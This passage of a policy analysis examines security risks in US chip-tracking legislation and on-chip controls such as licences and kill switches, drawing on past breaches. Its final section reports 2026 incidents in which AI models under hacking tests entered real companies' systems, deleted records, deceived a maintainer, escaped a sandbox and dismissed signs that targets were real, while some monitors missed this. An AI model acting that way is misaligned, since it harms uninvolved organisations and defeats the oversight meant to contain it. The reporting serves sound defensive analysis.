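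The most dangerous record for that purpose could come from audits, the simplest way of complying with the bill. Timed replies place a chip only to within tens of miles, while an auditor's report might give the street address, the hall and the number of chips in it. The debate over the bill has concentrated on timing, probably because it is new, but someone planning a burglary or a bombing would find the audits more useful. By the smuggling estimate above, a chip is worth roughly $36,000 to $50,000, so a list of lightly guarded storerooms would interest even criminals who have no views on AI policy.

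The last row of the table poses different risks. The readings reveal when an operator's machines are busy, and the CAIS Action Fund itself says that power patterns could reveal AI training schedules, which a competitor would like to know. The software versions show which machines lack the latest fixes, so this part of the log resembles the lists of unfixed flaws that intruders read at Mozilla and Microsoft. Neither kind of reading is needed to tell which country a chip is in.

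Some of this risk does not come from oversight. Large operators monitored their chips long before anyone proposed to track smuggling, and some chose Fleet Intelligence because it finds failing parts. The November requirement adds little risk for these operators, but it adds more for a neocloud that kept its readings on its own machines and must now send them to Nvidia, which also stores its competitors' readings. Nvidia has not said whether such a company could send only its chips' locations.

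Some parts of a log also stay useful to a thief for longer than others. An operator can update its software in a week, which makes the old version numbers useless. Last month's busy periods are only a weak guide to next month's. But a data centre stays in place for decades and may keep the same chips for five years, so a stolen list of locations would stay useful for years.

### False entries

A smuggler would rather the regulator trusted an inaccurate log of where chips are, whereas someone who steals the log wants it to be accurate. After tampering, officials may also not know which other entries to believe, a problem theft doesn't cause because it leaves their copy intact.

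A false entry that implicates an honest company could seriously harm it. Under the June text, violating the chip rules would count as violating export law and carry the same penalties. Even without a penalty, a neocloud under suspicion might wait months for its next chips, and a rival could benefit from the delay.

Wrong suspicions will be common even if nobody tampers with anything. CSIS points out that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, and that some data centres have no connection to the internet, so a silent chip is not necessarily a stolen one. Suppose there are a million chips abroad, smugglers have taken 10,000 of them, and all of those have stopped replying. Suppose also that 3% of the other 990,000 are silent in a given month because they are in storage, under repair or switched off. That makes 29,700 honest silent chips, so only about one silent chip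 in four is smuggled:

10,000 ÷ (10,000 + 29,700) ≈ 25%.

These numbers are invented, but the problem remains with any realistic ones. It is less serious than it looks, though. Without the check, an inspector picking chips at random would find a smuggled one only once in a hundred tries. The alarm makes the search 25 times more efficient, provided that officials treat it as a reason to visit and don't punish companies because of an alarm alone.

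Visits are also the best protection against false entries, because they don't rely on the log. Nvidia's continued site checks help for the same reason. So do sales records held by someone else, though a second set of records gives thieves another target. Rehman, who acknowledges having no legal training, found a weakness in the bill. It calls for "periodic" audits, which could mean visits on a fixed schedule, and an operator with something to hide could prepare for those. Nuclear inspectors make some of their visits unannounced or at short notice.

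### Who objects, and to what

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington policy group, made the most specific security objection, which addressed the bill as first introduced in 2025. It warned that attackers who found a flaw in the checking mechanism could learn the location of chips in sensitive government, military and business systems. It argued that the danger would extend to the United States because manufacturers sell the same chips there. It also feared that later additions to the mechanism could let an attacker disable chips.

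The June text deals with much of this. Its requirements don't apply to chips in the United States, so an American agency would not have to run the checking software. But a British ministry's chips are exports, and the Commerce Department could list them in its record even if the ministry complied through an audit. The clause on kill switches, which would disable chips, says only that nothing in the bill directs the department to require them. It doesn't prohibit them, although the CAIS Action Fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" them.

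The chip industry has mostly argued that the checks might not work. Trade groups asked the House in July 2025 for a full technical review before any mandate, and in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor with a background in physics, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in private that they could of course do it, though they never put this in writing. MIT Technology Review reported his account, which Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises. Foster has an interest in saying so. But two weeks later Nvidia announced that its customers abroad must use a tool for verifying location, which makes it difficult to argue that the basic idea is infeasible.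 Nobody has shown, however, that it works against a well-funded smuggler.

Supporters reply that a rough location is much less revealing than what companies already collect, which is correct for timed replies. The CAIS Action Fund goes further and says that the data "stays with companies unless there's a problem to report". This may have been a fair description of how the Fund expected the bill to work, but the June text would let the department collect the location and end user of every covered chip whether or not anything had gone wrong. Supporters of the bill disagree about whether this record, which would be the bill's most attractive target for attackers, should exist. Rehman thinks it should be compulsory, because governments could later use it to verify an AI treaty.

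The Chinese government objects to the United States holding records of where chips are. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited claims by American experts that such chips could reveal their location or be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that they contained any backdoor. For an owner who distrusts the United States, the harm occurs when the US government receives the log, however well it then protects it.

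Beijing had other reasons to complain. Some of the chips that location checks would find are in China illegally, and suspicion of American chips helps Chinese manufacturers. But a customer in Paris or Abu Dhabi may have the same concern without those motives. CSIS compares the situation to that of the F-35 fighter jet, which several European governments have reconsidered buying, partly over American control of its software. The June text requires the Commerce Department to work out how its rules could apply in countries that restrict the transfer of data abroad. Keeping each country's records in that country might reassure customers, but it would also mean more custodians, some with little experience of defending this kind of target.

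Officials can't tell who is using a chip from its location, either. CSIS gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. To find out which, officials would need the customer records that cloud companies keep. Combining those with location records would produce a file that reveals more than either set of records alone.

### The athlete in the anti-doping database

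Sport already has a location register for surprise inspections. Top athletes have to tell anti-doping authorities where they will stay each night and name an hour each day when testers can find them. Many file this in an online system run by the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA). The system also holds test results and permissions to take otherwise banned medicines.

In August 2016 WADA announced that someone had obtained the password of Yuliya Stepanova, a Russian runner, and opened her account. Stepanova and her husband had exposed state-backed doping in Russia and were living at an undisclosed location in the United States. WADA noticed the intrusion and locked the account. At the time, it found no sign that the intruder had opened any other athlete's account. It is not publicly known how long the intruder had access.

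Stepanova's account was meant to hold the address where testers could find her, and she believed the intruder wanted her location. This is an inference, because WADA did not publish a list of what the intruder read, but it is hard to think of a better reason to open that one account. The couple moved to another home, and Stepanova said publicly that if anything happened to them, people should know it was not an accident.

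A larger breach followed within weeks. Intruders used an account created for the Rio Olympics to reach athletes' medical information several times between late August and mid-September, and a group calling itself Fancy Bears published some of it. The first athletes named included the American gymnast Simone Biles and the tennis players Serena and Venus Williams, all three of whom had permission to take the medicines listed. WADA later warned that some of the published documents did not match its records, so the public could not tell which leaked entries were true. In 2018 the United States charged seven Russian military intelligence officers over this and related intrusions.

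The theft of Stepanova's address put her in danger because she was in hiding, and WADA's rules had still required her to keep an up-to-date address on file. No earlier record had listed where she slept, so nearly all of that danger came from WADA's record. For most athletes, the theft would have been unpleasant but not dangerous, since fans and reporters often know where a famous runner trains.

The theft of a chip register would have the same uneven effect. Most entries would describe buildings that anyone can see from the road, but a few would describe places whose owners have good reason to keep them secret, such as an allied intelligence agency's computing centre. Averaged over all the entries, the harm would look fairly small. Unlike Stepanova, data centres have guards and fences, but a government that learned the register had been stolen could not move a building as quickly as she moved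 house.

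## Chips that can be inspected or restricted from a distance

On-chip controls are functions in a chip or its software that let an outside party inspect, license or limit the chip's use. These functions could also let an intruder interfere with the chips, whereas stealing a register of chips reveals only where they are. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe several such controls in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, based on a workshop in August 2024. They want engineers to develop these tools before governments decide whether to use them, because chip design changes take a long time to reach the market.

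The table starts with the control that gives outsiders the least power. A "key" here is a secret number that produces valid signatures.

| Control | What goes in | Who holds the key | What comes out | What a hostile holder of the key could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed workload report | The chip's count of its own operations, perhaps with fingerprints of the code and data | Each chip has its own; the maker has another that vouches for genuine chips | A signed statement of what the chip did | Falsify reports |
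| Limit on linking chips | A list of the chips it may exchange data with at full speed | The maker, or nobody if the factory fixes the list for good | A refusal to link with any other chip | Break up large groups of chips, if the list can change |
| Renewable licence | A signed permit for a certain amount of computing | The agency or company that issues licences | Permission to keep running | Withhold renewals from honest owners, or supply smugglers |
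| Remote disabling | A signed command | Whoever may send the command | A chip that stops working | Stop every chip the command can reach |

### Reports signed by the chip

To produce a workload report, a chip counts its operations with an internal meter and signs the total. An inspector can then add up the totals and compare them with what the developer says it has been doing. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting", and it aims to show that the developer has too little unexplained computing time left to have broken the rules.

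The margin has to be small. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its top speed. A tenth of those chips would perform about 10²⁵ operations in a month:

10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10²⁵.

A developer that accounted for 90% of its chips' time could therefore use the other 10% to complete a secret training run of 10²⁶ operations in ten months. A 2023 US order required developers to report runs of that size. Inspectors would want more detail to close that gap, such as snapshots of the chip's memory or fingerprints of the training code. Scher and Thiergart also suggest rerunning parts of the declared work in a data centre that everyone trusts. Each of these measures makes cheating harder but also gives an intruder more data to read.

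Someone who steals the reports learns when a developer trains its models and on what scale. O'Gara and colleagues also worry that a careless design could help a government that receives the reports lawfully to watch its citizens and suppress legitimate work.

An attacker who steals a key can falsify reports, but the theft would not stop any chip from working. A smuggler who has one chip's key can forge that chip's reports, while a forger who has the maker's key can invent chips that never existed. Inspectors would then have to doubt every report until the maker replaced its key.

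### Limits on linking chips

Training a leading model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange large amounts of data, while answering users' questions takes far less communication. A limit on the links between groups of chips uses this difference to allow ordinary business while preventing large training runs. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another, but their connection to everything else is just fast enough to send text to users and too slow for training across many groups.

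A January 2024 RAND paper proposed a version called the "fixed set", in which each chip works only with certain other chips. It was meant to allow more exports, because the US government might let a country buy chips that nobody could assemble into a supercomputer. The idea depends on training methods staying roughly as they are, but Scher and Thiergart point out that researchers keep getting better at training over slow connections.

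Fixing the list permanently at the factory prevents an intruder from changing it later, but also prevents an honest owner from replacing a broken chip with one from another set. A list that the maker can update allows such replacements and gives an intruder a way to split up a data centre. The chips would still run, but a developer halfway through a training run could lose weeks.

A maker might also use a linking limit for its own benefit. O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers have bought Nvidia's gaming chips and linked them for AI training, against Nvidia's terms, to avoid paying for data centre chips. They suggest that makers might welcome a control that kept the two markets apart. A regulator that approves the limit for safety would need to make sure the maker doesn't use it to raise prices.

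Nvidia has already tried to restrict what its chips do. In February 2021 it announced that a new gaming chip would run at about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that gamers could buy it before miners did. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit in some cases. By May 2022 outsiders had published a program that restored full speed.

The mining limit also became a target for extortion in February 2022, when a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and demanded that the company remove it. Nvidia confirmed that the group had taken employees' passwords and some company secrets, but did not say how long the intruders had been inside. The stolen material included two expired certificates for signing Windows software, which other criminals soon used to make malicious programs look like Nvidia's. Nvidia would presumably take more care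 over a control that governments relied on than over a consumer product feature, but governments would also want that control to withstand much stronger attackers than miners.

### Licences and off switches

In what O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing, an issuer signs a licence for a certain amount of computing, the chip's owner loads it, and the chip counts down that amount as it works. The chip doesn't need a constant internet connection to do this. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows until the owner loads another.

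Longer licences protect honest owners from an attack on the issuer, but they also let smuggled chips run for longer. Suppose licences last 30 days and expire on evenly spread dates, and owners renew them on the last day. If an attacker shuts down the issuer for three days, a tenth of the chips stop. If owners renew ten days early, none stop. A smuggled chip keeps running for up to 30 days after the issuer decides to stop renewing its licence. Year-long licences would make the same attack nearly harmless to honest owners, but they would give a smuggler up to about a fifth of the chip's useful life.

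With a kill switch, by contrast, the chip keeps running unless it receives a command to stop. This works poorly against smugglers, who can disconnect a chip from the internet so that the command never arrives. Honest owners keep their machines connected, so someone who stole the key to a kill switch could stop many of those machines at once. A stolen licensing key would let the thief run smuggled chips indefinitely, but not stop a chip that already had a valid licence, unless the designer had added a way to cancel licences. Honest owners are therefore safer with a licence than with a kill switch if someone steals the key, but less safe if the issuer goes out of service.

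Remote disabling sometimes works against thieves. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, according to CNN. Some of it travelled more than 1,000 km to Chechnya, where the thieves found that someone had locked it remotely. They apparently hadn't expected this, but a professional chip smuggler would.

Supporters of on-chip controls also think these controls could replace harsher rules. O'Gara and colleagues argue that if officials could locate and deactivate diverted chips, they might not need to stop sales to a whole country because some of its companies smuggle. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about verifying how exported chips are used. But they advise caution with any tool that both checks compliance and enforces it, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action. An intruder would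 then need to compromise more than one of them.

### What the threat models found

Published studies broadly agree that current chips could not enforce an AI agreement against a determined state. The main difficulty is that the likely attacker, a government that wants to cheat on the agreement, owns the chips and can spend years taking them apart in its own buildings. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want protection against physical tampering by attackers "up to and including" states.

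Scher and Thiergart single out the chip's private key, because anyone who extracts it can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue showed that such theft is realistic by extracting signing keys from Intel processors designed to protect them. They needed physical access to the machines, but their equipment cost less than $1,000. They reported that the theft could also undermine Nvidia's protected mode for AI chips. Intel and AMD, whose processors were also affected, replied that their products were not meant to resist this kind of physical attack. That answer is fair for a cloud customer who trusts the data centre's staff, but physical attacks are what a treaty inspector worries about most.

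Baker and colleagues write that built-in features could eventually give inspectors the clearest view of what a chip does, but that they come with "unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges". One difficulty is that a government has to trust that the companies that designed and made the chip did not hide anything in it. Inspectors would need a way to compare a scan of the finished chip with its published design, and some assurance that the design itself was sound.

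Some flaws also cannot be repaired after a chip is sold. In 2018 researchers disclosed one in the startup code of an Nvidia chip inside the Nintendo Switch, a games console. Nintendo had already sold more than 14 million consoles and could not fix them with an update, because the factory had written the code permanently into the chip. It corrected the flaw only in later consoles. The flaw let gamers run unapproved software, which did little harm to anyone else. A similar flaw in an AI chip's licensing system could make the licences useless on every chip already sold.

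Baker and colleagues warn that governments may have to replace insecure AI chips. Replacing 100,000 chips would cost $3.6 billion at $36,000 each, the low end of what smuggled chips seem to have cost in 2024. Few governments would pay that for a treaty that others might leave. It would probably be cheaper to put the checks in separate devices, such as the power sensors and taps on data links that Baker and colleagues also consider. Inspectors could replace a faulty sensor without replacing the chips. Scher and Thiergart describe another option, a secure processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. But a false alarm or deliberate triggering would destroy expensive equipment.

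These findings are less discouraging for milder uses. Another January 2024 report, by the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguished between chip owners with little reason to cheat, those who would cheat only in secret, and those who would cheat openly. Existing security features may be enough for a cloud company that wants to prove it still has its chips and would lose its supply if caught lying. They are much less useful against a country willing to cheat openly. The first *International AI Safety Report*, which an international group of experts published in January 2025, concluded that reliable hardware mechanisms for monitoring AI did not yet exist.

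### The kill switch clauses

The public debate in the United States has mostly been about whether the Chip Security Act, the bill on verifying the location of exported chips, would lead to kill switches. Both sides quote the bill accurately, but from different versions, and both claim more than the text supports.

Critics rely on the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced that May. It required the Commerce and Defense Departments to spend up to a year studying further controls, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips and ways to verify what work a chip was doing. If Commerce judged any of these controls appropriate, it would have had to require them on exported chips within two years. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) ordered the same study.

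The bill would have let officials require a kill switch without another vote in Congress. One permitted aim was any national security or foreign policy objective that the commerce secretary considered appropriate, so an owner in a country quarrelling with Washington could reasonably have worried. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy went too far, however, in concluding that American manufacturers would "in effect" have to install a kill switch. Officials could have studied the idea and rejected it, and the bill told them to analyse whether each method would introduce new vulnerabilities.

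Supporters of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) quote a clause that was not in the bill as introduced. The clause appeared in a July 2025 draft, and a version remains in the text that Huizenga offered in June 2026. Under the current version, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct" the secretary to require a control that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch". FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backed the bill, told members of Congress in March that the clause "ensures" that required controls do not affect functionality. The CAIS Action Fund described the clause as a prohibition.

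The clause is weaker than that, because the secretary could still choose a kill switch. The June text also keeps a general instruction to study "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use that the secretary thinks appropriate, and lets the secretary make improved controls compulsory afterwards. A company that challenged a kill switch in court could argue that Congress plainly disliked the idea, and might win. Congress could settle the matter by replacing "direct" with "authorize".

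| Text | Study of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips | Clause on kill switches | Adding controls later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, May 2025 | Required | None | Compulsory if officials judge a control appropriate |
| House draft, July 2025 | Apparently deleted | Does not direct officials to require one | Compulsory if officials judge a control appropriate |
| House amendment, June 2026 | Gone | Does not direct officials to require one | Optional, even if officials judge a control appropriate |

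The June text is safer than the original in other respects. It drops the study of workload verification and the open-ended foreign policy aim, and it requires officials to prioritize reducing cybersecurity risk when they develop new controls. But it also weakens one safeguard. The July 2025 draft said that the bill did not direct officials to require anything that would "undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip. The June version says "meaningfully undermine", apparently to leave room for a control that weakens security a little.

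*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported in July that the Senate's own defence bill would include the act, so the wording could change again if congressional leaders do not choose the June version.

Nvidia's main objection, which doesn't depend on any one version of the text, is that kill switches "create single points of failure". It compares them to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. This is a strong argument against a kill switch with one key, but a weak one against a signed report, which can't shut a chip down. Nvidia also says its chips run medical scanners and air-traffic radar, but the June text covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres.

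Nvidia said in the same post that optional software under the user's control was not a backdoor. Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring software, will no longer fit that description for neoclouds abroad once they have to use it. But it cannot switch anything off, so Nvidia has not contradicted what it said about kill switches.

Nvidia's signing key is already a single point of failure. The company's data centre chips check that their basic software carries its signature, so an attacker who obtained the key could do great damage. But owners decide when to install an update, and can test it on a few machines first. Most of the added risk of a kill switch comes from taking that decision away from them.

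### Wiretaps used by the wrong people

Telephone networks offer the closest precedent for a control that was built for the authorities and then taken over by someone else. Many countries require phone companies to be able to tap calls under a court order, so the makers of telephone exchanges build in wiretapping.

Vodafone's Ericsson-made exchanges in Greece contained the tapping function in 2004, but Vodafone had not bought the separate software for handling police requests. From about August that year, intruders used unauthorised software to switch on the function and listen to more than 100 phones, including those of the prime minister, several ministers, senior officials and journalists. The taps continued until March 2005, when Ericsson traced a problem with text messages to the unauthorised software. Vodafone removed it within days, which probably warned the intruders and made them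 harder to find.

The Greek government disclosed the affair in February 2006, and a regulator later fined Vodafone €76 million. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for an American who had worked at the US embassy in Athens. Nobody has established publicly how the software got into the exchanges.

The Athens case shows the risk of a maker installing controls for possible later use. Vodafone lacked the software to use the tapping function for the police, but intruders could still use the function. That software would also have kept a record of authorised taps, and comparing the record with the exchanges might have revealed the others. O'Gara and colleagues want tools that governments can "choose to use (or not use)", which makes sense given how long chips take to design. But someone has to guard these tools even when governments don't use them, and companies tend to neglect unused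 features.

In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported a much larger intrusion in the United States. It said that Chinese hackers, whom security researchers call Salt Typhoon, had broken into phone companies, including AT&T and Verizon, and might have had access for months or longer to the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. In November the FBI and CISA confirmed that hackers linked to China had stolen many customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information covered by court orders. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of wiretap targets to learn which of its agents the FBI had noticed. By the end of December the White House had counted nine affected companies.

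Judging by the confirmed thefts, the 1994 law that requires American phone companies to support wiretaps was only partly to blame, though some commentators blamed it for the whole affair. The court-order information existed only for surveillance, but phone companies keep call records for billing and running their networks, so the hackers could have stolen those without any wiretap law. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in January 2025 that the same law obliged phone companies to secure their networks, and withdrew the ruling that November.

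Chip controls are safer than wiretaps in some ways. A wiretap has to be hidden from the person on the phone, so an illegal one can also go unnoticed. A chip's owner can know that it sends a report, read the report before it is sent and notice an unexpected command. A wiretap also copies whole conversations, while a well-designed chip report contains only a few numbers. Phone companies may handle thousands of court orders a year, so many employees need access to the wiretap system, whereas an agency might disable chips once in a decade.

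Chip controls are more dangerous than wiretaps in other ways. A licence or an off switch can stop a service that hospitals and banks depend on, whereas a wiretap copies calls without cutting them off. Phone companies also normally want their wiretap systems to be accurate, while some chip owners would want the controls on their chips to fail. The designer of an on-chip control has to keep outsiders from taking it over and owners from disabling it, and these aims can conflict. For example, an owner who can inspect and replace all the software on a chip to remove a hidden danger can also remove the control.

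### A stolen signing key and a mass shutdown

The danger to a licensing or reporting system is closer to what happened to Microsoft in 2023. Microsoft used secret keys to sign the digital passes that prove an email user has logged in. A Chinese hacking group obtained one of the keys and used it to forge passes. For at least six weeks in May and June 2023, the group read email at 22 organisations and in more than 500 people's accounts, including those of Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, and the US ambassador to China. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

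The State Department noticed the intrusion in mid-June because it paid for extra activity logging, which Microsoft later made free for more customers. Microsoft blocked the stolen key, but nobody has determined how or when it was stolen. In April 2024 a government review board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

The key was meant for consumer accounts and worked on government ones only because of a mistake in Microsoft's software. It dated from 2016, and Microsoft should also have retired it years earlier. The company used to replace such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. A chip licensing agency would be similarly tempted to put off replacing a key when nothing seemed wrong, because replacing it on hundreds of thousands of chips could accidentally stop some of them from working.

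On February 24, 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers used the satellite company Viasat's own management system to cut off its customers. They entered the part of the network that managed customers' modems through a misconfigured remote-access device, then sent commands that made tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe stop working. Viasat did not say how long the attackers had had access. In Germany, operators lost their remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines, though the turbines kept running. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

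Viasat had built the management system to run its service, and no regulator had asked for it. The system gave Viasat much the same power over modems that a kill switch would give an agency over chips, and the attackers didn't need to break into each modem separately. Some customers waited weeks for service to return, and Viasat sent out nearly 30,000 replacement modems. The owner of a disabled AI data centre might wait much longer for new chips, unless the designer had provided a way to switch disabled chips back on.

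## Test environments and the organisations that run them

Unlike the systems described so far, an evaluation sandbox has to contain the model being tested as well as keep intruders out. In 2026, models under test broke into real companies several times. Most known break-ins by people happened at contractors and vendors working for AI developers.

A company that tests a new model's hacking ability typically holds:

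- login credentials for a model that the public cannot use
- test questions and answers that the developer is not supposed to see
- transcripts of everything the model did
- findings about what the model can do and which of its safeguards failed
- sometimes the developer's confidential documents

Developers normally add filters that block requests for help with hacking or weapons. Testers often have these filters switched off to learn what the model could do for someone who got past them. Test transcripts might be worth stealing as well as testers' credentials, because a successful test can leave working attack code in its transcript.

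Leaked test questions do damage more slowly. If they end up in a developer's training data, the next model may score well because it was trained on the answers. On a test of knowledge about dangerous viruses, that would make the model look more dangerous than it is. On a test of honesty, it would make the model look safer than it is, which is worse. Writing a replacement test can take months.

Some testers also examine developers' own defences. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading models, spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Until Anthropic fixed the weaknesses, METR's notes on them would have been as useful to an intruder as Mozilla's list of unrepaired flaws.

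### Tests that reached real companies

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, 2026, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. It reported the results on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found six test runs, out of 141,006, in which a model entered the real systems of an outside organisation. Four of the six runs entered the same company's systems, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

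In each test, a model was instructed to break into an invented company and told that it had no internet access. The machines were in fact connected to the internet, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company whose test environments Anthropic was using. In the incident that Anthropic considered the most damaging, the model targeted a real company with the same name as the invented one, took login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, a malicious software package stayed in a public repository for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model then entered more of that company's infrastructure. The third involved one company's web application, and the model stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

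Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on July 23, the day it began the search, and notified the three organisations four days later. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Anthropic found a fourth incident in August because it was collecting transcripts for METR to review. Its first search had missed some transcripts, including one from January in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. That break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It published the results on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, where it also disclosed that the model in the shared-name case had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

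Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which seems low, but evaluators repeat these tests thousands of times. At that rate, someone who ran 10,000 of them would have about a one in three chance of at least one break-in:

1 − (1 − 1/23,500)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 35%.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but four of the six were repeats of one test, so the real risk depends heavily on which tests an evaluator uses.

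Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure, because the models had believed their instructions about the internet. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless in pursuing the task and tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. In a simulated repeat of the software package case, Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Telling a model where the boundary lies is therefore poor protection unless something else enforces it.

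Some automatic monitors can also mistake real activity for a simulation. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

### The British government's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its test models internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times in July 2026 with seven models. In ten of those runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software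 project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped everything within an hour of the alert. Anthropic took seven months. But AISI's alert came from general network monitoring, because it was not monitoring the test itself. AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had explicitly told the models what they were forbidden to do online.

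Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's rate. The comparison is not very meaningful, because AISI's figure comes from one hard challenge with internet access deliberately left open, while most of Anthropic's runs were of other tests. The difficulty of the challenge probably mattered. In some runs, an error in AISI's instructions led the model to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. Such an error would normally make only the score unreliable, but here it also gave the model a reason to look outside the sandbox.

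Both organisations have since tightened their tests. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access, is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets similar conditions for every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards. Testers should normally work without internet access, verify the isolation before each evaluation, and phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of as descriptions that might be false. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models until these conditions were in place.

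### One evaluator and four developers

The misconfiguration at Irregular also affected Anthropic's competitors. On August 5 Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). In a statement to CNN, a Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). On August 4 OpenAI had reported an incident at an outside evaluator, which ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* also identifies as Irregular. ComplexDiscovery treats this incident as separate from the Hugging Face case.

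In September, Google confirmed that Gemini models had entered three companies' servers in May during a test by Irregular, according to Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026). The models reportedly retrieved no information. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that Google had learned of the break-ins at the end of July but thought they did not require public disclosure. Google confirmed them only after a newspaper had published the story.

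Four leading AI developers had thus relied on one company's network settings. Irregular was a specialist that had raised $80 million in September 2025, and the developers had good reason to share it. A firm that tests many models gets better at testing, and its results are easier to compare. But when a shared evaluator makes a mistake, every developer that uses it can have the same accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore called the incidents a problem in the evaluation supply chain. Irregular's mistake explains how the models reached the internet, but not why most of them kept attacking when the evidence suggested that their targets were real.

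Irregular acknowledged that it had provided internet access unintentionally, CyberScoop reported. It has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to an unnamed source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Its public account satisfied few specialists. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward complained that it gave no dates and nothing an outsider could check. The article also noted that Irregular had not said how many incidents there were. AISI's report gave both dates and a total. Private evaluators have less freedom to publish because their results belong partly to their customers, but Irregular could at least have given the number of incidents.

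The Hugging Face case is more worrying for the future because a correct configuration would not have been enough to prevent it. Closing an internet connection left open by mistake would have prevented the break-ins during Irregular's tests, but OpenAI's models escaped a closed sandbox by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI did not know at the time that its models were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

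Most of the harm in these incidents was risk that the tests themselves added. The models were told to attack something and ran without the filters that, according to Anthropic, would have blocked the behaviour in its released models. But Anthropic also gives some partners access to Mythos 5 without those filters for real work, so the same recklessness might have appeared there. Anthropic's own checks before release had not warned of anything this severe. The tests revealed the problem, but the harm fell on the companies whose systems the models entered, which had not agreed to take part.

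### Break-ins at contractors and vendors

The clearest case of unauthorised access to a restricted model involved Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release and offered it only to selected organisations. Two weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's computing environment and had no evidence that it extended beyond that environment.

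The group told Bloomberg that it had avoided using the model for hacking, but that is only its own account. A criminal group or an intelligence agency with the same access would have had no reason to contact a journalist. No weights leaked, so Anthropic could end the access once it knew. The case is still troubling because Anthropic had restricted access specifically to keep the model from people it had not chosen, and the restriction failed on the first day.

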